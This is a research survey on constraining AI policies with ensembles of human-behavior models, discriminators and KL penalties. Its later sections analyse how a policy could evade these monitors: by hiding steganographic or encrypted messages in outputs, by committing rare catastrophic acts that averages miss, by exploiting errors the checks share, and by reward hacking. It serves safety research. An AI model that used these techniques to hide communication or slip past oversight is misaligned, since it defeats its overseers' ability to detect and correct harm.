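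The convergence can be extremely slow. If ten numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^(21/22), so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps. For text, someone would also have to define a distance under which nearby conversations call for similar replies.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Requests can safely become rare only if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

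Ensembles can also be used to encourage varied behavior. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains several predictors on slightly altered copies of the demonstrations to estimate how uncertain the demonstrator's actions are. The estimate is provably correct only in simple settings. Where uncertainty is high, the method adds random variation to the imitator's actions, whereas a pessimistic imitator would ask for help. The variation gives later reinforcement learning more behavior to choose from.

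## Do real ensembles catch what a single model misses?

Real ensembles catch mistakes that only some of their members make, but miss those that all members share. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have tested a strong reward-maximizing policy against an ensemble of models of human behavior. The closest work uses ensembles of language models, reward models, or imitators in control tasks.

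### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models when some of them may be unsafe and nobody knows which. The developer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, a limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. The algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability of that output under every model.
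3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all k.

If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains.

The table applies this to the three models of a teacher from the previous section, with s = 2. Consensus sampling treats the models equally, so it does not use their posterior weights.

| Action | Average of the two smallest probabilities | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
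|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.96 |
| Question | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.69 |
| Silence | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.05 |

An attempt draws each action with the probability in the third column and accepts it with the probability in the last column. The second column is the product of the two, which is the probability that the attempt outputs that action. The second column adds up to 0.8, so one attempt fails 20% of the time and three attempts all fail 0.8% of the time.

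The safety guarantee follows from the second column. For any output, the average of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. The chance of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the guarantee doesn't require choosing one. If silence is the unsafe action and R is 3, the two safest models have an average risk of 0.5%, so the bound is 3 × 0.5% = 1.5%, and the true risk is about 0.6%.

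With s = 1 and a single attempt, the algorithm outputs each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any model gives it, and abstains the other 35% of the time. The pessimistic imitator follows the same rule when it keeps all three models, but asks a human for help instead of abstaining. With s = 2, Model 2 can no longer rule out an action on its own, and the algorithm occasionally outputs silence because Model 1 gives it a probability of 1%.

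The distribution of accepted outputs could serve as a reference model, although Kalai and colleagues do not train a policy to maximize a reward. In the example, this distribution gives each action at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times its average probability under any two of the models. A policy within 10 nats of this distribution is therefore within 10.2 nats of the average of the two best models. This bound helps only if that average is close to human behavior.

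### When safe models rarely agree

Consensus sampling is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this by the overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability any safe model gives that output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R.

The overlap can be tiny for long texts. Suppose a reply involves 500 independent choices between two wordings, and one safe model takes the first option 60% of the time while the other takes it 40%. Their overlap is below 1 in 25,000. If the third model has no overlap with either, the algorithm needs more than 50,000 attempts on average to accept anything, and allowing that many attempts raises the risk bound by the same factor.

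Real text may be less extreme, because a model that starts with one convention tends to keep using it. But Kalai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Nikhil Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap even between language models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions, and suggest steering the models toward one small trusted model.

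Their image experiment avoids this difficulty. One of three image sources secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its pictures, and consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none of those pictures across 30 prompts. The abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. However, the other two sources were both Janus-Pro-7B, so their overlap was perfect. The experiment shows that the algorithm rejects an output that is likely under only one source, but not how often independently developed models would agree.

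### Hostile members and a proposed repair

A month later, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objected that consensus sampling abstains too often and becomes weak when an adversary controls the unsafe models. The adversary can give good outputs a very low probability, which makes the algorithm reject them.

In the teacher example, suppose an adversary controls Model 3 and puts all its probability on silence. The chance of accepting an answer drops from 0.96 to 0.69, and the share of attempts that fail rises from 20% to 55%. Silence still gets through in only 0.5% of attempts, within the guaranteed bound, but its share of the accepted outputs rises from 0.6% to 1.1% because fewer attempts succeed.

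The proposed repair, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It stores the rejected outputs and, if every attempt fails, shortlists those with the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, where n is the total number of models, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

The paper tested both methods on simulated probability distributions derived from small Qwen models, with 8,000 repetitions. The table shows the results when the hostile models colluded. The paper reports the first and last rows, and the middle row is what remains after subtracting them.

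| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 1.45% | 67.90% |
| Response from a hostile model | 15.60% | 32.10% |
| No response | 82.95% | 0% |

The repair leaves a user who must have an answer much better off, but a user who can wait receives about twice as many responses from hostile models. These counts include every response from a hostile model, including any harmless ones, so they do not measure the risk that the original guarantee limits.

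The repair's safety proof also assumes that the chance of every attempt failing is negligible. That chance is the original method's abstention rate, which was 72–83% in these tests, so the assumption did not hold. The repair removes abstention, which is the most valuable part of the method for detecting behavior that no human would produce.

### Why averaging gives no model a veto

Developers can also build several reference models into the training penalty. Most methods average the models, so the majority can outweigh one that assigns an output a much lower probability. Suppose six of seven equally weighted reference models give an output the same probability and the seventh gives it a probability a million times lower. The ordinary average falls by only 14%. The geometric mean, which results from adding up separate KL penalties, falls by a factor of about 7, or 2 nats. Under the minimum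 rule, the probability falls by a factor of a million, or 13.8 nats.

If any reference model gives an output a probability of exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so, as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* points out, this mean covers only outputs that every reference allows. The paper also analyzes a penalty in the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), which leads to the ordinary average and covers any output that at least one reference allows. Language models almost never give a probability of exactly zero, so in practice neither method lets a single model rule out an output.

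In the same example, the harmonic mean falls by a factor of about 143,000. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024) use this mean in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, but they also limit how far the references can differ. They found that references unlike the policy's starting model could make training unstable, so they keep every other reference's log-probability within a margin of the first one's. With a margin of 10%, if the first reference gives a response a log-probability of −50, no other reference can count as lower than −55. A reference that gives the response a probability a million times lower would otherwise be at −63.8, so the limit removes almost two thirds of the gap in log-probability.

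Le and colleagues report gains averaging 1.2% over a single reference on general benchmarks, using two or three references. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* tried seven references with a policy of half a billion parameters. On one dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, beat every combination. On a second dataset with longer responses, only one combination beat the single references, and Le and colleagues' method broke down numerically within five batches. The paper suggests that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent, and that one model is enough for this.

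All these experiments measured ordinary performance, such as how well a model predicts which of two responses people prefer. They give developers little reason to use several references to improve quality, but they did not test whether the extra references would catch strange behavior.

### Ensembles of reward models

The closest experiments on optimizing against an ensemble use reward models, which score how good a response is rather than how human it is. Their results apply here only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because in both cases the policy exploits errors in a learned scoring model.

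In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels and stood in for the true reward. In some runs, they mislabeled 25% of the examples to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

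Suppose an exploit gets an inflated score from one of the five models, so that its scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, while an honest response scores 1.5 on all five. Averaging the scores ranks the exploit higher, by 2 to 1.5. Taking the minimum ranks the honest response higher, by 1.5 to 1. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 also ranks the honest response higher, because the exploit's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0 while the honest response stays at 1.5.

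The results followed this pattern in experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a search over up to 12,500 responses per prompt (8.4 nats of KL divergence). In the search, the true reward never started to fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the average when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating the decline took a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered performance.

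This is good evidence that combining models cautiously protects against errors that vary between them. But the setup hid some shared errors. Because a neural network defined the true reward, any bias in that network, such as scoring long answers too highly, counted as correct.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used labels from people and found more serious limits. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. When two such models each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on two tasks.

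Ensembles of five models with different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one run, and both kinds beat single models. But with every ensemble, the policy still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In the same experiments, taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than other ways of combining them, which Coste and colleagues had not found.

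The finding about pretraining matters for models of human behavior because the easiest way to build an ensemble with the least compute is fine-tuning one base model several times, and the resulting models would probably share many of its mistakes. Changing the seed before pretraining helps, so Hubinger's worry that networks from the same process behave alike is only partly right, but each additional member then takes far more compute to train.

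### How much a shared error matters

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these limits mathematically. They split each judge's error into a part common to all judges and a part of its own. Averaging reduces the individual parts, and disagreement reveals them, but neither affects the common part. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent judges:

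J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and 100 are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer cannot detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge rates a response two points too high, the scores are the same as for a response that is two points better. The developer needs an outside check, and if that check is another model, its errors complicate the comparison.

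Their analysis also covers search. If an optimizer draws K responses and picks the one with the highest average score, then, apart from any constant bias for the prompt, that score exceeds the response's true quality by an expected amount of at most

σ · √(2 · log K / J_eff)

Here σ is the typical size of one judge's error and J_eff is the number of independent judges from the previous formula. For 12,500 responses and a σ of 1 point, the limit is 4.3 points with one judge, 3.4 with five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.9 with five independent judges.

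The limit grows slowly with K, but it assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, and remain so wherever the optimizer searches. A strong optimizer may find rare outputs that violate this assumption because every judge greatly overrates them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) describes an experiment in which a policy defeated a varied ensemble. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained to solve school math problems. Its reward was the average judgment of four models from different families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Using the minimum judgment might have worked for longer, because a low judgment from any one model would have kept the reward low, but the paper's ensemble experiment used only the average.

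### Do language models fail independently?

Shared errors are easiest to measure on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that when two models both miss a question, they often give the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

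*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) also found that models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on questions they got wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These results are strong evidence against averaging and voting, but weaker evidence against a veto, which needs only one model to disagree. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. A system that acted only on unanimous answers would rarely have given a wrong answer, but it would also have withheld many correct ones.

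The reliability of unanimous answers depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all agreed on 85% of the problems in a standard math test, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. On a harder set of olympiad problems, they all agreed on 53%, and accuracy was 92.5% on those problems, compared with 73.4% on the full set. But on two tests of broader expert knowledge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time.

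*Unanimously Wrong*, a medical study by Wang, Wang and Yang from October 2026, reports the most discouraging result. The study's question-answering system collects eight answers, looks up evidence if they differ, and repeats this until all eight agree or eight rounds have passed. The final level of agreement hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.512, where 0.5 is guessing.

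That figure understates how well agreement works in general. The system usually stops when it reaches unanimity, so final agreement is nearly the same for every question and could not have distinguished between them well. First-round agreement scored 0.677. The eight answers also came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so they are closer to repeated answers from one source than to eight independent opinions.

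Of the 746 unanimous first-round votes, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder medical exam, 79.0% were wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested unanimous answers by retrieving evidence against them and asking the model again. On three benchmarks, the model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. Challenging unanimous answers can therefore reveal some shared errors, although most of the wrong answers did not change.

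Models of human behavior may also share errors, since they learn from much the same text and have similar designs. If that text contains few examples of how people act in some unusual situation, several models could easily overestimate the probability of the same strange response. None of these studies measured that or let an optimizer search for questions that the models all got wrong.

### Disagreement as a training signal in control tasks

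In control tasks, researchers have trained policies directly to avoid disagreement among models of a demonstrator. Kianté Brantley, Wen Sun and Mikael Henaff introduced disagreement-regularized imitation learning in 2020. It first trains several policies to copy the expert's actions. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the reward for the next stage, in which a policy learns by acting:

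- +1 if the variance of the copies' probabilities for the policy's action is at most q
- −1 otherwise

The threshold q is set near the top of the range of variance found in the expert's data. The copies should agree in situations like those the expert encountered and disagree elsewhere, so the reward teaches the policy to return to familiar situations after a mistake. This addresses a common weakness of plain imitation, in which small errors lead the policy into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger errors.

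*Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the reward's two fixed values with a continuous score that averages zero. A policy then presumably gains less from prolonging or shortening an episode. In a navigation task and two simulated movement tasks, agents trained this way on only a handful of demonstrations behaved more like the expert, by several measures, than agents trained with earlier methods.

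*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) extends the method to driving from camera images. It raises a problem for any fixed threshold, because a more capable policy can reach different situations and change the typical size of the variance. A level of disagreement that signaled trouble for one policy may then be normal for another.

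These methods use disagreement much as a reference ensemble would, but under easier conditions. The demonstrators in the driving study were trained policies instead of people, and the agents in CMZ-DRIL had no separate task reward that could make them act differently from the expert. A policy also receives the original reward when the copies agree, even if they are wrong. If all of them wrongly predict that the expert would stop in some unfamiliar place, a policy can get +1 at every step by going there and standing still.

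## What harmful behavior could pass all three tests?

A policy could pass a discriminator, a reference ensemble and adversarial imitation by hiding harmful content in ordinary-looking outputs, or by doing harm so rarely that the averages barely change. It could also do harmful things that people also do, or act in situations that no person has faced, where every model has to extrapolate. The tests can also reject useful behavior because it is unlike a human's.

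### Messages hidden in ordinary outputs

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an unsigned article on a website about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical case in which people always produce photos of cat drawings. An imitator produces similar photos but hides messages in them (steganography). The discriminator can't detect the messages, so it can't tell the imitator's photos from human ones.

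Something similar happened in an image experiment with CycleGAN, a system nobody had designed to hide anything. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Discriminators checked that the results looked like real maps and photographs. Training also penalized any difference between a photograph and the version rebuilt from its map.

Although a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the rebuilt photographs included details not visible in the map. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, though that part of the map looked solid gray. The first network had stored the information in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, or compressing it as a JPEG,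 was enough to ruin the rebuilt photographs.

The hidden information was harmless, and a better discriminator might have found it, since the pattern became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the contrast. The incentive to hide it is more worrying, because both networks scored better when the signal got through, and the second became more sensitive to faint signals as training continued. AI systems that share a reward could have the same incentive to communicate in ways that a discriminator misses.

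One remedy is to destroy the hidden signal without trying to read it. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) added a filter to CycleGAN that removes fine-grained patterns from generated microscope images of cell nuclei. The filtered images were more useful for training another network to outline nuclei. For text, a trusted model could paraphrase each output before anyone uses it. That would remove most messages stored in word choice, but probably not those stored in the choice of facts or examples.

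### Encrypted messages and the KL penalty

Encryption can make hidden messages much harder to detect. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) uses a 1998 definition under which a method is perfectly secure if the KL divergence between ordinary text and message-carrying text is zero. A language model normally chooses at random among plausible next words, but a sender can use the bits of an encrypted message to choose them instead. Encrypted bits look random, so a reader without the key sees text with the usual word frequencies.

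The KL penalty has an advantage over a discriminator here, because it uses the policy's own probabilities as well as its text. Suppose the reference model gives two words a probability of 1/2 each, and the policy always picks the one that its hidden message requires. The log-ratio for that word is log 2, so each hidden bit uses 0.69 nats. A limit of 10 nats per conversation therefore allows about 14 hidden bits. An ideal discriminator would also detect the message, since it has access to the exact probabilities, but a real one might have to break the encryption.

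Fourteen bits are enough for a short signal, and over 10,000 conversations these signals can add up to about 18 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words. A light penalty also constrains the policy much less than a fixed limit does. With GAPT's weight of 0.001, hiding 100 bits would lower the policy's reward by only 0.07.

### Scoring the probability of real human answers

The Arbital article proposes retrodiction as an alternative to a discriminator. The imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers, and its score is the log of the probability it gave to the answer a person actually wrote. Hidden messages can't improve this score. If the imitator moves half its probability from ordinary cat photos to photos with messages, it loses log 2, or 0.69 nats, on every human example.

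Ordinary language-model training works this way, so most of the reference models described earlier learned by retrodiction. The protection applies only while prediction is the whole objective. Once reinforcement learning adds another reward, hidden messages may again increase the reward a policy receives.

Arbital also lists two weaknesses. A probability-based score does not show how good an imitator is in absolute terms, because nobody knows the best possible score. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator never does, a discriminator can detect the difference by checking the solutions.

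The other weakness is computational, since a behavior can be easy to produce but hard to predict. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that states a large number and then lists its prime factors. A writer can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that predicts the text from left to right receives the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which may be infeasible.

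Their main theorem is more favorable to retrodiction. Suppose a test flags the model's next k tokens more often than real ones, with a difference of a between the two rates. Shifting the model's probabilities away from what the test flags would then lower the prediction loss by at least a²/4k per token. So if a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by much, no test of limited size can find a large difference. The developer doesn't need to train a discriminator to get this result.

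The guarantee is hard to use in practice. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, and the running time it allows grows exponentially with k. The bound on the model's size also contains a factor of 1/ε⁴, where ε is the largest difference that may remain. If ε is 1/1,000, that factor is a trillion. The tests also start from real documents, while a policy trained on a reward may reach situations those documents don't contain.

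### One terrible act in 1,000 outputs

Suppose a policy behaves exactly like people, except that once in 1,000 outputs it does something terrible that no human would do. Even the best classifier would then correctly guess whether a single output came from the policy or a person only 50.05% of the time.

Someone who inspects n random outputs will miss the act entirely with probability 0.999^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need

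n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If the act happens once in a million outputs, they need about 3 million. A system that produces a million outputs a day would commit the more common act about 1,000 times a day.

The other tests also average over outputs. If the reference model gives the act a probability of one in a billion, the log-ratio for the act is 13.8 nats, but the policy's KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats per output. If the strictest model in an ensemble gives the act a probability of e^−100, the divergence is still only about 0.09 nats. In adversarial imitation with D as the reward, the act lowers the policy's average reward by about 0.0005.

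Limits on total divergence help. In the one-in-a-billion case, 1,000 outputs use about 13 nats, so a total limit of 10 nats would stop the policy from keeping up this rate for all 1,000. A more direct remedy is to judge each output before it takes effect. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Paul Christiano proposes an evaluator that tries to tell an AI system's actions from a person's. A person is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so an evaluator that can recognize catastrophe can treat it as a sign of the AI and reject that action, whatever the evaluator's average accuracy.

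The evaluator has to recognize a terrible act that it may never have seen before, and it can raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are terrible acts, and the evaluator catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary outputs. It stops 990 terrible acts, misses 10 and raises 9,990 false alarms.

Ordinary reward hacking is unlikely to stay this rare, because training makes exploits that raise reward more common. Rare acts are a greater concern when one success is enough, for example if a policy could take control of its own reward. They are also a concern when they are triggered by a cue that never appears in training, because even a huge number of training samples would not reveal them.

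### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator with relatively few distinct outputs can fool every discriminator of a given size. In their construction, the generator memorizes random samples of the real data and produces nothing else.

The proof works much like an opinion poll. For any one discriminator, the average score on a large random sample will be close to the average on all the real data. A discriminator with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different tests. If m is large enough, the two averages agree within ε for all of those tests at once. The required m is roughly

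p / ε²

apart from constants and a logarithm. For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is about 100 million outputs. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because its size is the limit.

This result is less alarming for safety than it may seem, because every output in the construction is a real human output. The generator lacks variety but does nothing inhuman. For a discriminator with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 700 billion outputs, so even the lack of variety is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a discriminator may find no difference only because it is too weak.

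Later research answers the problem in two ways. In one, *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) designs the discriminators for a particular class of generators. The discriminators only have to detect differences that those generators could produce, so a well-chosen set of discriminators can rule out a serious loss of variety. This guarantee depends on knowing the kind of generator in advance, which is difficult when the generator is a large language model.

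*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It used pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that efficient tests can't distinguish from a random one. For example, a generator that stretches a 100-bit seed into a 200-bit string can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings. Nearly all of the possible strings never appear, but an efficient test can't detect this.

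Under a standard cryptographic assumption, quite simple networks can provably produce distributions that are far from the target without any discriminator of practical size detecting the difference. This holds even if the discriminator is much larger than the generator, as long as its size grows only polynomially. When one such generator was built, a neural discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish its output from random data.

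The theorem proves that such generators exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Ordinary training seems unlikely to discover a cryptographic construction by accident, though a policy that can write code might use one deliberately. In a language model, a KL penalty could reveal such a construction for the same reason it reveals encrypted messages, because the policy's probabilities show when earlier words completely determine later ones, even if the text looks random. A discriminator that reads the policy's internal activations might also find the seed.

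### Situations that no person has faced

All three tests depend on data about what people would do, but no such data exists for situations that people have never been in. For example, an AI system might coordinate thousands of copies of itself or have to answer in a millisecond. A discriminator trained on ordinary human behavior still returns a score in these situations, and several reference models may give similar answers only because they extrapolate in the same way.

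David Krueger's LessWrong post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes how an imitator might go wrong in such situations. People plan, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions should learn to plan somewhat as they do, but probably not in exactly the same way. If people plan over a limited period, the model might learn to plan without a time limit. The two kinds of planning could lead to the same actions in familiar situations and very different ones elsewhere. Krueger is quite uncertain how much the problem matters and gives reasons for doubt, including that the mistakes may be harmless.

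Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that human data contain plenty of evidence against unlimited planning. Even someone who spends hours agonizing over a paper's wording does not try to take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. A model that plans like a person in most situations and without limit in a few would also be an oddly complicated explanation of the data. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be easy to distinguish from a human.

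This is a good reply for a system that only imitates, though a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning. It does not extend to a policy that maximizes reward while staying close to an imitator, and Cohen and Hutter explicitly limit their claim to imitation. An imitator that gives a dangerous plan a probability of one in a million will rarely carry it out, but a policy trained on a reward may select such plans.

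Developers can also collect human samples in the situations that the AI actually reaches. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a system that usually acts on its own but sometimes pauses before an action, either at random or when another AI system flags a possible mistake. A person then studies the situation and chooses an action without seeing the one the AI proposed. The evaluator guesses which action came from the person, and the AI is rewarded if the guess is wrong.

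The person may need AI assistants to understand the situation, in which case the human samples depend partly on those assistants. Random checks are also likely to miss rare acts unless thousands of checks are run.

### Harmful things that people do

Some people lie, run scams or write malicious software. A discriminator trained on their behavior will classify the same behavior from a policy as human, and accurate reference models will give it a realistic probability, so better models of people don't solve this problem.

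Reward can then make a rare human behavior common. Suppose 1% of people would deceive a customer in some situation, and deception earns a reward of 1 while honesty earns 0. If we add an ideal discriminator's log-odds to the reward with a weight of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of deception by e^5, or about 148. It then deceives about 60% of customers, but its KL divergence from the human distribution is about 2.1 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would allow this even with a perfect reference model.

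One remedy is to choose the demonstrators carefully and remove harmful examples. This kept later cheating near zero in the arithmetic experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, where cheating was easy to find. Subtle manipulation is harder to filter out, and reviewers may disagree about which examples count as manipulation.

Cohen and Hutter's argument suggests a limit on how harmful an imitator's learned behavior could be, because the people it copies have never taken over the world. But that limit applies to what each person can do. An AI system could have the same humanlike conversation with millions of people, far more than one scammer could reach. A test that examines each conversation separately would miss this difference in scale.

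### Useful behavior that looks inhuman

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. After the match, Google reported that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Google DeepMind now calls the move pivotal and creative.

A policy that always played such a move would be log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the model of human play. A limit of 10 nats per game would allow one such move but not two, and only if nearly everything else looked like ordinary play. The ideal discriminator would give the move a D of about 0.0001, so adversarial imitation would strongly discourage it.

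Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss, had the same 1 in 10,000 rating. A rule that rejected every move this unlikely would have rejected a brilliant human move along with the machine's. The rating measures how unlikely a move is for human players in general, so it can't distinguish an exceptional person from a program.

Training an AI system to imitate people can also rule out its only good option. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail just as the person does. A robot that always fails is log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the person, while one that stacks slowly is infinitely far away, because the person never does that. By this measure, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

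Whether a task reward helps depends on how it is combined with the discriminator's output. Multiplying the two, as VARL does, gives the robot nothing to learn from, because failure and slow success both earn zero. Failure earns zero because the task reward is zero, and slow success earns zero because an ideal D is zero there. Adding them gives slow success a reward of 1 and failure about 0.05. But addition worked worse than multiplication on VARL's arithmetic task because it also rewarded cheating, so neither rule is best for every task.

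Christiano proposes that the person do the task in a way that the AI can copy, such as by stacking the blocks slowly. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star but the AI can't learn to do so. The discriminator may learn that only humans collect stars, and the AI may then chase stars, lowering its score. If the person stops collecting them, the discriminator has to find another difference.

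This works only when the person and the AI have some method in common. Christiano notes that if a person can only walk and an AI can only crawl, they share no way to move. A person also can't demonstrate a move like move 37 without first thinking of it, although AI assistants might suggest it.

Whether to forbid unusual behavior therefore depends on the task. In Go, a bad move can at worst lose the game, so there is little reason to forbid strange moves. A strange mathematical proof is also easy to accept if a program can check every step. A strict limit is much easier to justify for actions that nobody can check in advance or undo afterward, such as releasing an engineered organism, even if the limit sometimes blocks a good idea.
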